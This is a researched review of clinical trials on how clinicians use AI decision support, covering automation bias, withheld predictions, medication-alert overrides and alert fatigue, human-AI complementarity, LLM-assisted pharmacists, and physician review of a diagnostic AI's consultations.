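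Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states, mostly physicians but also physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of these. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics to remove excess fluid in heart failure, and steroids for COPD, so clinicians had three treatment decisions to make for each patient.

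Each clinician assessed nine patients from their histories, test results and chest X-rays. They assessed the first three without AI. For the other six, the AI gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100, and in three of these cases at least one score was potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the screen replaced the potentially harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed the rest.

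The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and abstention recovered five of them. The improvement came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments, which fell almost to the level without AI. Clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. A few unnecessary doses of an antibiotic usually do less harm than leaving severe pneumonia untreated.

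Clinicians can read a missing output as reassurance. Suppose a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD, and a message that the model defers to the doctor on pneumonia. Heart failure is a likely cause and explains the breathlessness, so the doctor orders a diuretic and moves on. Nothing on the screen prompts her to consider antibiotics.

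Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may take the AI's deferral to mean that it found no disease, or the conditions with visible scores may come to mind more easily. The first mistake is understandable, because much clinical software, such as the kind that marks mammograms, displays no alert when it finds nothing wrong. A deferral is not evidence for or against pneumonia, because the AI would have flagged an obvious case and given a low score to a patient who obviously had none. A doctor who considers only the first possibility might take the deferral as a sign that the patient does not have pneumonia.

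Clinicians in the abstention group had been warned against this mistake. Before the AI cases, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Abstention raised the rate of missed treatment by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice, but by only two points among those who had. Experience with decision support may therefore help more than a warning. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

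The experiment probably tested abstention under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system has to estimate its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and might hide more correct ones. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in missed treatments.

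Jabbour and colleagues told participants that all nine cases would take about 20 minutes, but they do not compare the time spent under each design. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated cases slightly harder with abstention (1.27) than without AI (1.17). The extra work would depend on how often the system abstains. Medicine manufacturers face the same trade-off when they decide how confident inspection software must be to judge a vial without a human.

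Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could reduce the missed treatments. A developer could also have the screen ask about any condition the AI did not assess, with a question such as "Pneumonia not assessed: does this patient need antibiotics?", and require an answer before the doctor can close the case. This would add cognitive forcing only for those conditions. The experiment did not test this design.

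### Why judging first may help in one trial and fail in another

The trials differed greatly in how often the AI was wrong.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Errors in the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnoses and next steps for written cases | 70 physicians | None planted; the AI alone scored 87% to 90% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Heart sounds, normal or abnormal | 48 physicians and final-year students | 10% of verdicts at first, 100% at the end |
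| Qazi and colleagues (2026) | Diagnostic reasoning on written cases | 72 physicians with AI training | Planted in three of six recommendations |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Three treatment decisions per patient | 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners | At least one potentially harmful prediction in three of six AI cases |

Only Everett and colleagues tested an AI without deliberately making its output worse or choosing cases because it got them wrong. The other trials show what happens when errors are common. Their participants had more chances to become suspicious of the AI than a doctor who sees one error a month, but also more chances to be misled.

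Judging before seeing the AI's answer seemed to work in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians' scores rose by about seven points after they saw it, but seemed to fail in the heart-sound study. People may have behaved in much the same way in both. If reviewers tend to move towards the AI's answer after giving their own, their scores will rise when the AI is usually right and fall when it is usually wrong. If so, the gain in the Everett trial does not show that judging first made physicians better at recognising bad advice.

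But in the last three blocks of the heart-sound study, participants were right more often than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its wrong verdicts. Reviewers' options when they disagree with the AI probably matter too. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study had a full written case, reference works and a table of evidence for and against each diagnosis. They could also add one of the AI's diagnoses to their list without giving up all their own. In the heart-sound study, the AI gave only a one-word verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", without a reason. A participant who disagreed could only replay the same recording and then keep or abandon her answer.

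The participants' knowledge may also have mattered. Nearly half of those in the heart-sound study reported no professional experience, whereas Everett and colleagues' participants were all licensed physicians working on cases in or near their own field. However, Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect their results. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to plant errors in a trial like Everett and colleagues', or give heart-sound participants a way to investigate disagreements.

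Until someone does this, judging first looks most promising where the reviewer can find out why she and the AI disagree. If the doctor weighs the 80-year-old and calculates a different kidney function from the program's, she can compare the inputs and find the outdated weight. Where reviewers can't make such a comparison, a hospital could require a further test or a colleague's opinion, but this could be expensive. In the earlier example, doctors who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time disagree on 30% of heart sounds, so sending every disagreement for an ultrasound would mean 300 scans for every 1,000 recordings.

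The meaning of "first" is also less clear in a live consultation. The trials gave participants all the facts of a case at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient and forming their own ideas. A suggestion at that stage can influence which questions the doctor asks, and therefore which facts she bases her judgement on. If the system waits until she has finished, its suggestions come too late to prompt questions she forgot to ask.

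## Ignored medication alerts

Interfaces that require clinicians to make their own judgment first, or that withhold doubtful predictions, are meant to keep people from following software too readily. Doctors and pharmacists tend to rely too little on medication alerts, dismissing most of them, including some correct ones. Researchers have studied this underreliance longest in prescribing and dispensing.

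### From the prescriber to the pharmacist

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, develops a urinary infection. Her doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. The hospital's interaction checker finds both drugs in the patient's record and interrupts the order with a warning. The doctor can choose another antibiotic or override the alert and pick a reason from a menu. She picks "will monitor", meaning she intends to test the patient's clotting over the next few days and lower the warfarin dose if necessary.

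The order then goes to the pharmacist, whose software may show him the same warning. He can check whether anyone has ordered the clotting test and phone the doctor if nobody has. But he may assume she has dealt with the problem, while she assumes he would call if anything were wrong. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 severe alerts that physicians and pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah overrode over four months in 2020, even though each alert required a comment. More than half concerned drug interactions.

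Alerts at the pharmacy stage can still work. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a warning that covered only eight dangerous drug pairs. After its introduction, the rate at which pharmacies dispensed these pairs together fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions, though other changes in the same period may explain part of the drop. The review also includes a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results. With alerts, 33% of target drugs were ones that patients should have avoided or received in a different dose, compared with 49% without alerts.

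### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a harmful interaction, and the checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful prescriptions. It also flags 10% of the 990 harmless ones, which makes 99 false alerts. Only 9 of the 108 alerts, or one in 12, are correct.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports on a hospital where 10.5% of medication orders triggered an alert. The researchers checked 382 alerts for 20 drugs against patients' records and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose those drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the clinically relevant share of all the hospital's alerts was probably higher.

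Harmful interactions are rare, so the false alerts depend almost entirely on specificity. A more sensitive checker would hardly improve the odds.

| Checker | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Sensitivity 100%, specificity 90% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 9 | about 10 | nearly half |

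With no other information, a doctor would be right to think that an alert from the first checker probably didn't identify a harmful interaction. If she spent two minutes on each of the 108 alerts, she would need 24 minutes for every harmful interaction she found. That may be worthwhile if the interaction causes bleeding, but perhaps not if it causes mild nausea and a sicker patient is waiting.

At these odds, a doctor who dismisses every alert is right 99 times but lets all nine harmful combinations through. She could often tell the true alerts from the false ones by reading them, because she knows things about the patient that the checker does not use. But after hundreds of false alerts, she may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians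 overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

### What an override rate measures

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of how clinicians respond to drug-drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. A 2024 meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, found an override rate of 90%.

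Even a perfect reviewer would override 99 of the 108 alerts, or 92%, so rates this high are not necessarily a sign of careless review. But a reviewer who clicked through nearly everything and stopped at nine alerts more or less at random could have the same rate. On average, fewer than one of those nine would be a true alert, so about eight more patients would receive a harmful combination than with the perfect reviewer.

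Researchers ask experts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, physicians or pharmacists compared the stated reason for the override with guidelines and the patient's record. The experts considered between 63.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate for drug-allergy alerts, and between 0% and 95% for drug-interaction alerts.

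The range is too wide to show much about how clinicians in general behave. Experts within a study usually agreed with each other, so most of the variation probably comes from differences in hospitals, alerts and standards of judgement. Two studies in the review both covered 2009 to 2011, but experts judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate in one and 68.2% in the other.

The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, but clinicians accepted only 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Of the 158 overrides they judged inappropriate, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Another 21.5% risked serotonin syndrome, a dangerous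 excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

An override also doesn't mean the doctor ignored the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override the alert to complete the order and later stop one of the drugs or arrange a heart tracing (ECG). The software would still count the alert as overridden.

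*QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* measured what clinicians did after alerts about drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat on an ECG, and so trigger a dangerous rhythm. Within a day of the alert, clinicians had ordered an ECG or changed the treatment in 60.2% of cases on a geriatric ward and 45.2% on an orthopaedic ward. Within a week, the figures were 91.9% and 80.6%. Nearly all of these actions were ECGs. Only three of 154 patients had a drug changed, and in all three the ECG had shown a clearly prolonged interval.

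If only drug changes count as a response, clinicians ignored 98% of these warnings. However, most patients had an ECG, which would reveal the danger, though some would probably have had one without an alert. Many of the drugs also had safer alternatives, so in those cases switching drugs may have been better than monitoring.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that an override rate can't show alert fatigue. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Suppose a pharmacist acts on eight of nine true alerts in his first month and four of nine in a month a year later, and rightly overrides all 99 false alerts in both months. His override rate rises only from 93% to 96%, but he lets five flagged interactions through instead of one.

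The measure still needs testing, and it would require experts to review samples of alerts repeatedly. Few researchers have attempted anything like it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

One remedy is to sort alerts into tiers and interrupt the prescriber only for the more dangerous drug combinations. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) studied this approach in hospital inpatients in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, compares a site that used tiers with one that did not. Prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other. For second-level alerts, the rates were 29% at the tiered site and 11% at the other.

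The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how much attention prescribers paid, because the most severe alerts at the tiered site were hard stops, which block the order. Second-level alerts allow a better comparison because prescribers at both sites could refuse them. Prescribers at the tiered site accepted these alerts more than twice as often, possibly because they saw fewer interruptions, but the sites may also have differed in other ways.

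A hard stop prevents clinicians from dismissing an alert by reflex because it removes the option to proceed, but this is safe only if the software is right about the patient. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, 1,981 physicians and nurse practitioners took part. The main measure was whether they refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Penn Medicine reports that they refrained after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

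The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four were harmed as a result.

The hard-stop group received 194 alerts. If its prescribers had behaved like the control group, they would have reordered the drug about 85 more times. The hard stop therefore prevented roughly 21 risky prescriptions for each treatment it delayed. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the ten-minute measure of ordering did not capture. Some patients can take the two drugs together safely if doctors monitor the clotting test closely, so not all of the 85 prescriptions would have been mistakes.

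A hospital could keep the block but reduce the delays by letting an on-call pharmacist release an urgent order immediately. The pharmacist would have to understand why the doctor wants the combination.

Reviews differ on how much alerts in general benefit patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit, although one found more surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic use in heart surgery.

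*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only interaction alerts and included only randomised trials and prospective studies with a control group. It covered eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is compatible with a useful benefit as well as some harm. This review is still more relevant to interaction alerts than the larger review, which also includes other kinds, such as dosing alerts for patients with weak kidneys, for which it found compelling evidence of benefit.

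### Filtering alerts and asking for reasons

Software can also use more information before showing an alert. In Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians often overrode allergy alerts because the patient had already tolerated the drug. If the record shows this, the software can suppress the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explores this approach. Similarly, an interaction checker could withhold its warning about a drug that raises potassium if that morning's blood test was normal, and show it if the level started to rise.

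A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested drug interaction alerts filtered by place of care. The software warned only about combinations that pose a high risk to intensive care patients, whom staff already monitor closely. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the reduction may come from introducing alerts rather than from filtering them. The trial counted the combinations patients received, not the resulting injuries.

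Any filter may remove a true alert along with the false ones. Suppose it removes 80 of the 99 false alerts and one of the nine true ones. The remaining 27 alerts include eight true ones, so about three in ten are correct. If the tired pharmacist who acted on four of nine true alerts now acts on seven of eight, he prevents three more harmful combinations, even though the software detects one fewer. If he still acts on the same share of true alerts, the filter saves him time but makes patients slightly less safe.

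The mildest remedy is to ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert. This makes them pause and tells the pharmacist what they were thinking, but a menu of reasons is easy to click through. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them, most often with "will monitor as recommended" (33%) or "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two other Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts of all kinds, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason.

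These counts can't show whether the question changed anyone's mind, since they include no comparison with alerts that didn't ask for a reason. They also don't show whether the promised monitoring took place. A hospital could make the reason more useful by linking it to an action. If the doctor chose "will monitor" for the woman on warfarin, the software could prepare an order for the clotting test and alert the pharmacist if the doctor had not signed it by the next day.

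### Pharmacists working with an LLM

Rule-based checkers mostly compare drugs with a list, whereas an LLM can also read the doctor's notes. In principle, it could therefore recognise that a warning does not apply to a patient, or find a problem that no rule covers. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, using 40 complex fictional patients whose prescriptions contained 91 errors based on real ones from a hospital in Singapore.

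Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and, at least a day apart, different cases with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had an hour and a half for seven or eight cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had done best of five models in an earlier stage. To score a point, the reviewer or model had to name the drug and the problem and propose a suitable, safe action.

| | Pharmacist alone | LLM alone | Pharmacist with LLM |
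|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found and correctly handled | 46% | about 51% | 61% |
| Reported problems that were real | 52% | 35% | 57% |
| Serious errors caught | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

The pharmacists did best with the model's help, but the differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The results for serious errors are the most promising, although there were only 29 such errors.

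Pharmacists also did worse on one common task with the model's help. They correctly handled 43% of the errors in dose, frequency or duration, compared with 52% when working alone. Some may have accepted wrong advice, as did the physicians who were given advice with planted errors. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned local or up-to-date dosing rules. Yet the model's overall accuracy was 49% when it could consult the hospital's own drug guides and 51% when it could not.

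The study did not compare the LLM with ordinary alerts, so it cannot show that pharmacists would ignore the LLM's warnings less often. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five LLMs on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. It does not answer this question either, because it tested the models without a pharmacist.

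False warnings could be a bigger problem on a ward than in Ong and colleagues' cases, where errors were common. Their patients had a median of 13 medication orders, so very roughly one order in six contained an error. At that error rate, about one in three of the problems the model reported was real. If the model raised false warnings at the same rate per order among 1,000 prescriptions with 10 errors, it would find about five of the errors and raise about 200 false warnings. Only about one warning in 40 would be right, a smaller share than with the simple checker in the earlier example. Newer models may be much more precise, but a hospital would have to measure their precision on ordinary prescriptions, most of which contain no error.

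## Whether clinician and AI together do better than either alone

Hospitals that put a human in the loop hope that the clinician and the AI together will outperform either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. In the Singapore study, pharmacists working with an LLM scored higher than either the pharmacists or the LLM alone, though the difference may have been due to chance.

It is easier for a clinician and AI together to do better than the clinician alone than to do better than either alone. Suppose doctors choose the right antibiotic dose for 80% of patients, a program does so for 90%, and doctors using the program do so for 85%. The program has helped the doctors, but five more patients in every 100 would have received the right dose if nobody had reviewed its suggestions. A trial that only compared doctors with and without the program would show that it helped them,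 but not that it did better alone.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The accuracy of the final decisions depends on what the reviewer does when the AI is right and what she does when it is wrong:

joint accuracy = AI accuracy × chance that the final decision is right when the AI is right + AI error rate × chance that the final decision is right when the AI is wrong

Suppose the program is right 90% of the time. The doctor's final decision is right in 95% of the cases where the program is right and 40% of those where it is wrong.

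0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895

Suppose a dosing program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician working alone would be right in 800. When she reviews the program's doses, she corrects 40 of its 100 errors but replaces 45 of its correct doses with wrong ones. Together they are right in 895 cases, which is much better than the clinician alone but slightly worse than the program alone. To beat the program, she would have to correct more than 45 errors.

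It gets harder for a clinician to improve on an AI program's results as the program becomes more accurate. If the program chose the correct dose 96% of the time and she changed 5% of its correct doses to wrong ones, she would introduce 48 errors per 1,000 cases and have only 40 to correct, so she would make the result worse even if she caught every error. She could do better by intervening less. If she overrode a program with 90% accuracy only when she was very sure, she might keep 99% of its correct doses and catch 25% of its errors, which would raise accuracy to 91.6%.

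Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition for complementarity in yes-or-no decisions. It applies when the reviewer never departs from an answer that she and the AI share. The pair then does better than either alone only if she is right more than half the time when she keeps her own answer against the AI's, and the AI is right more than half the time when she switches to its answer.

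They applied this framework to seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77 | 73 | 80 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 |
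| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart tracings | 59 | 70 | 66 |

Clinician and AI together did better than either alone only in the first three studies, where the clinicians alone did better than the AI alone. The X-ray study had by far the largest gain, but only seven orthopaedists took part.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows how the others fell short. In the large-bowel study, final decisions were right 95% of the time when the AI was right and 42% of the time when it was wrong. In the knee study, the radiologists resisted the AI's errors much better, with 66% of final decisions right when the AI was wrong. But only 80% were right when the AI was right, and the radiologists lost more accuracy there than they gained by resisting its errors.

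Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that people can become too reliant on a strong AI to correct its mistakes, but their own counts suggest that underreliance caused far more errors than automation bias. In the knee study, radiologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 238 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The first mistake was more than five times as common as the second in all four studies where the pair failed to beat the AI. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have contributed to the underreliance. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI.

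### Accuracy across many studies

Larger reviews also show that AI can help clinicians without the team outperforming both the clinician and the AI alone. Gupta reports in Hindustan Times that an analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI, and some did worse. Gupta does not say which tasks the successful teams performed.

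Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on generative AI from all fields, including medicine. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured scores is partly better by luck, especially in small experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

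The team's 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found that the result depended on whether the human or the AI was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations beat the better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was. The seven clinical studies fit this pattern. If it holds generally, combinations that outperform both members will become rarer as AI improves, unless people change how they work with it. One possible change is to divide the work between people and AI. Combinations that did this performed better in the newer analysis, although the studies may also have differed in other ways.

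These averages provide little information about most clinical decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. The studies were concentrated in diagnostic interpretation, with fewer on screening, triage or treatment decisions, and they defined effectiveness inconsistently.

Some recent comparisons favour the AI alone by a wide margin. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 Chinese physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. The physicians averaged 53 points out of 100 unaided, 61 with reference material and 66 with an AI system. The system's own strategies were shorter than those of the physicians who used it, but scored 19 points higher.

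The score measures how fully a strategy states the requirements that a panel of 20 senior doctors set for the case. A physician who would routinely test a patient's lungs before surgery but doesn't write it down loses points without putting anyone at risk. Some of the 19 points may therefore reflect more thorough writing rather than better treatment. However, physicians' separate judgements of whether a strategy was acceptable tended to agree with the score, though far from perfectly.

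Other comparisons are less clear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored about as well as physicians who used it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44).

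### Patients in Kenyan clinics

Higher scores on test cases don't guarantee better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, led the consultations. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to an electronic record with an LLM (GPT-4o) and 51 to the same record without it. The LLM automatically commented on what the officers typed, and they were free to ignore the comments.

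Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the LLM group and 401 to the other, while a second contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the LLM to one more.

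Experts who reviewed the notes of 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the LLM (odds ratios 1.74 and 1.71). These ratings may overstate any improvement in care, because an LLM can improve a note without changing what the patient receives. Among patients with a fever, for example, the two groups did not clearly differ in how often officers used antibiotics correctly. Better care would also have been hard to detect in the main outcome, since about 98% of patients in both groups did well.

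Officers may have missed some of the benefit by rejecting good advice. The system used red alerts for its most serious concerns, and experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

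The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether clinician and AI together did better than either alone. An AI-only group would still have needed someone to examine the patients and type in the findings.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The LLM in the Kenyan clinics commented on the officers' work, whereas Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to determine how much human attention each mammogram received. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that there were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

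*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes an AI that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table combines figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), epocrates, ReachMD and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

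| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group.

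The gain in sensitivity is firmer, but roughly two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer appear afterwards. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some grow too slowly ever to harm the woman. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

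At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI doesn't show how the AI would perform alone. It does support dividing the work, since the second reader's time went to the mammograms most likely to show cancer and the women did at least about as well.

### Physicians who review an AI's consultation afterwards

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a more radical division of work, in which the AI talks to the patient and a physician reviews the case later. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text, while a second AI component checks each message and removes any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. The system then writes a case summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads these alongside the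 full transcript, edits them where necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the interviews and wrote the drafts under the same restrictions, and experienced physicians reviewed their work too. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE higher than both groups on most measures, including the quality of the interview, the diagnoses and the plan. Decisions after review were also better when g-AMIE had prepared the case.

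The clinicians may have done worse than they would in practice, because the study didn't allow them to give patients advice during interviews, as they normally would. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates their performance. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the early-career physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this way of working.

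Physicians reviewed g-AMIE's cases in less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research. The comparison is between studies rather than randomised groups, and it does not show how carefully physicians would review their fortieth case of the day.

Measuring what the review contributed requires comparing each draft before and after the physician's edits, because the drafts were already good enough to produce good final decisions. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer who added this would have made a valuable edit even if she changed nothing else. But she would have had to notice something missing from a well-written note, which is harder than spotting a wrong statement. She also had only the transcript to work from, so she could not learn anything g-AMIE had failed to ask about unless she requested a follow-up.

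### Trials in which clinicians get used to the AI

As clinicians use an AI repeatedly, they may come to trust it too much, stop reading its alerts or learn when it tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

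The problem is worst when a trial randomises patients rather than doctors, so that each doctor works sometimes with the AI and sometimes without it. Suppose doctors who have never used the AI are right 80% of the time. With it, they are right 88% of the time at first, but only 84% after several months, when they have stopped checking it closely. By then they are also out of practice, and without the AI they are right only 76% of the time. A trial that compared their decisions with and without the AI at that point would show a benefit of eight percentage points, but introducing the AI would have improved their accuracy by only four, because they would otherwise have stayed at 80%.

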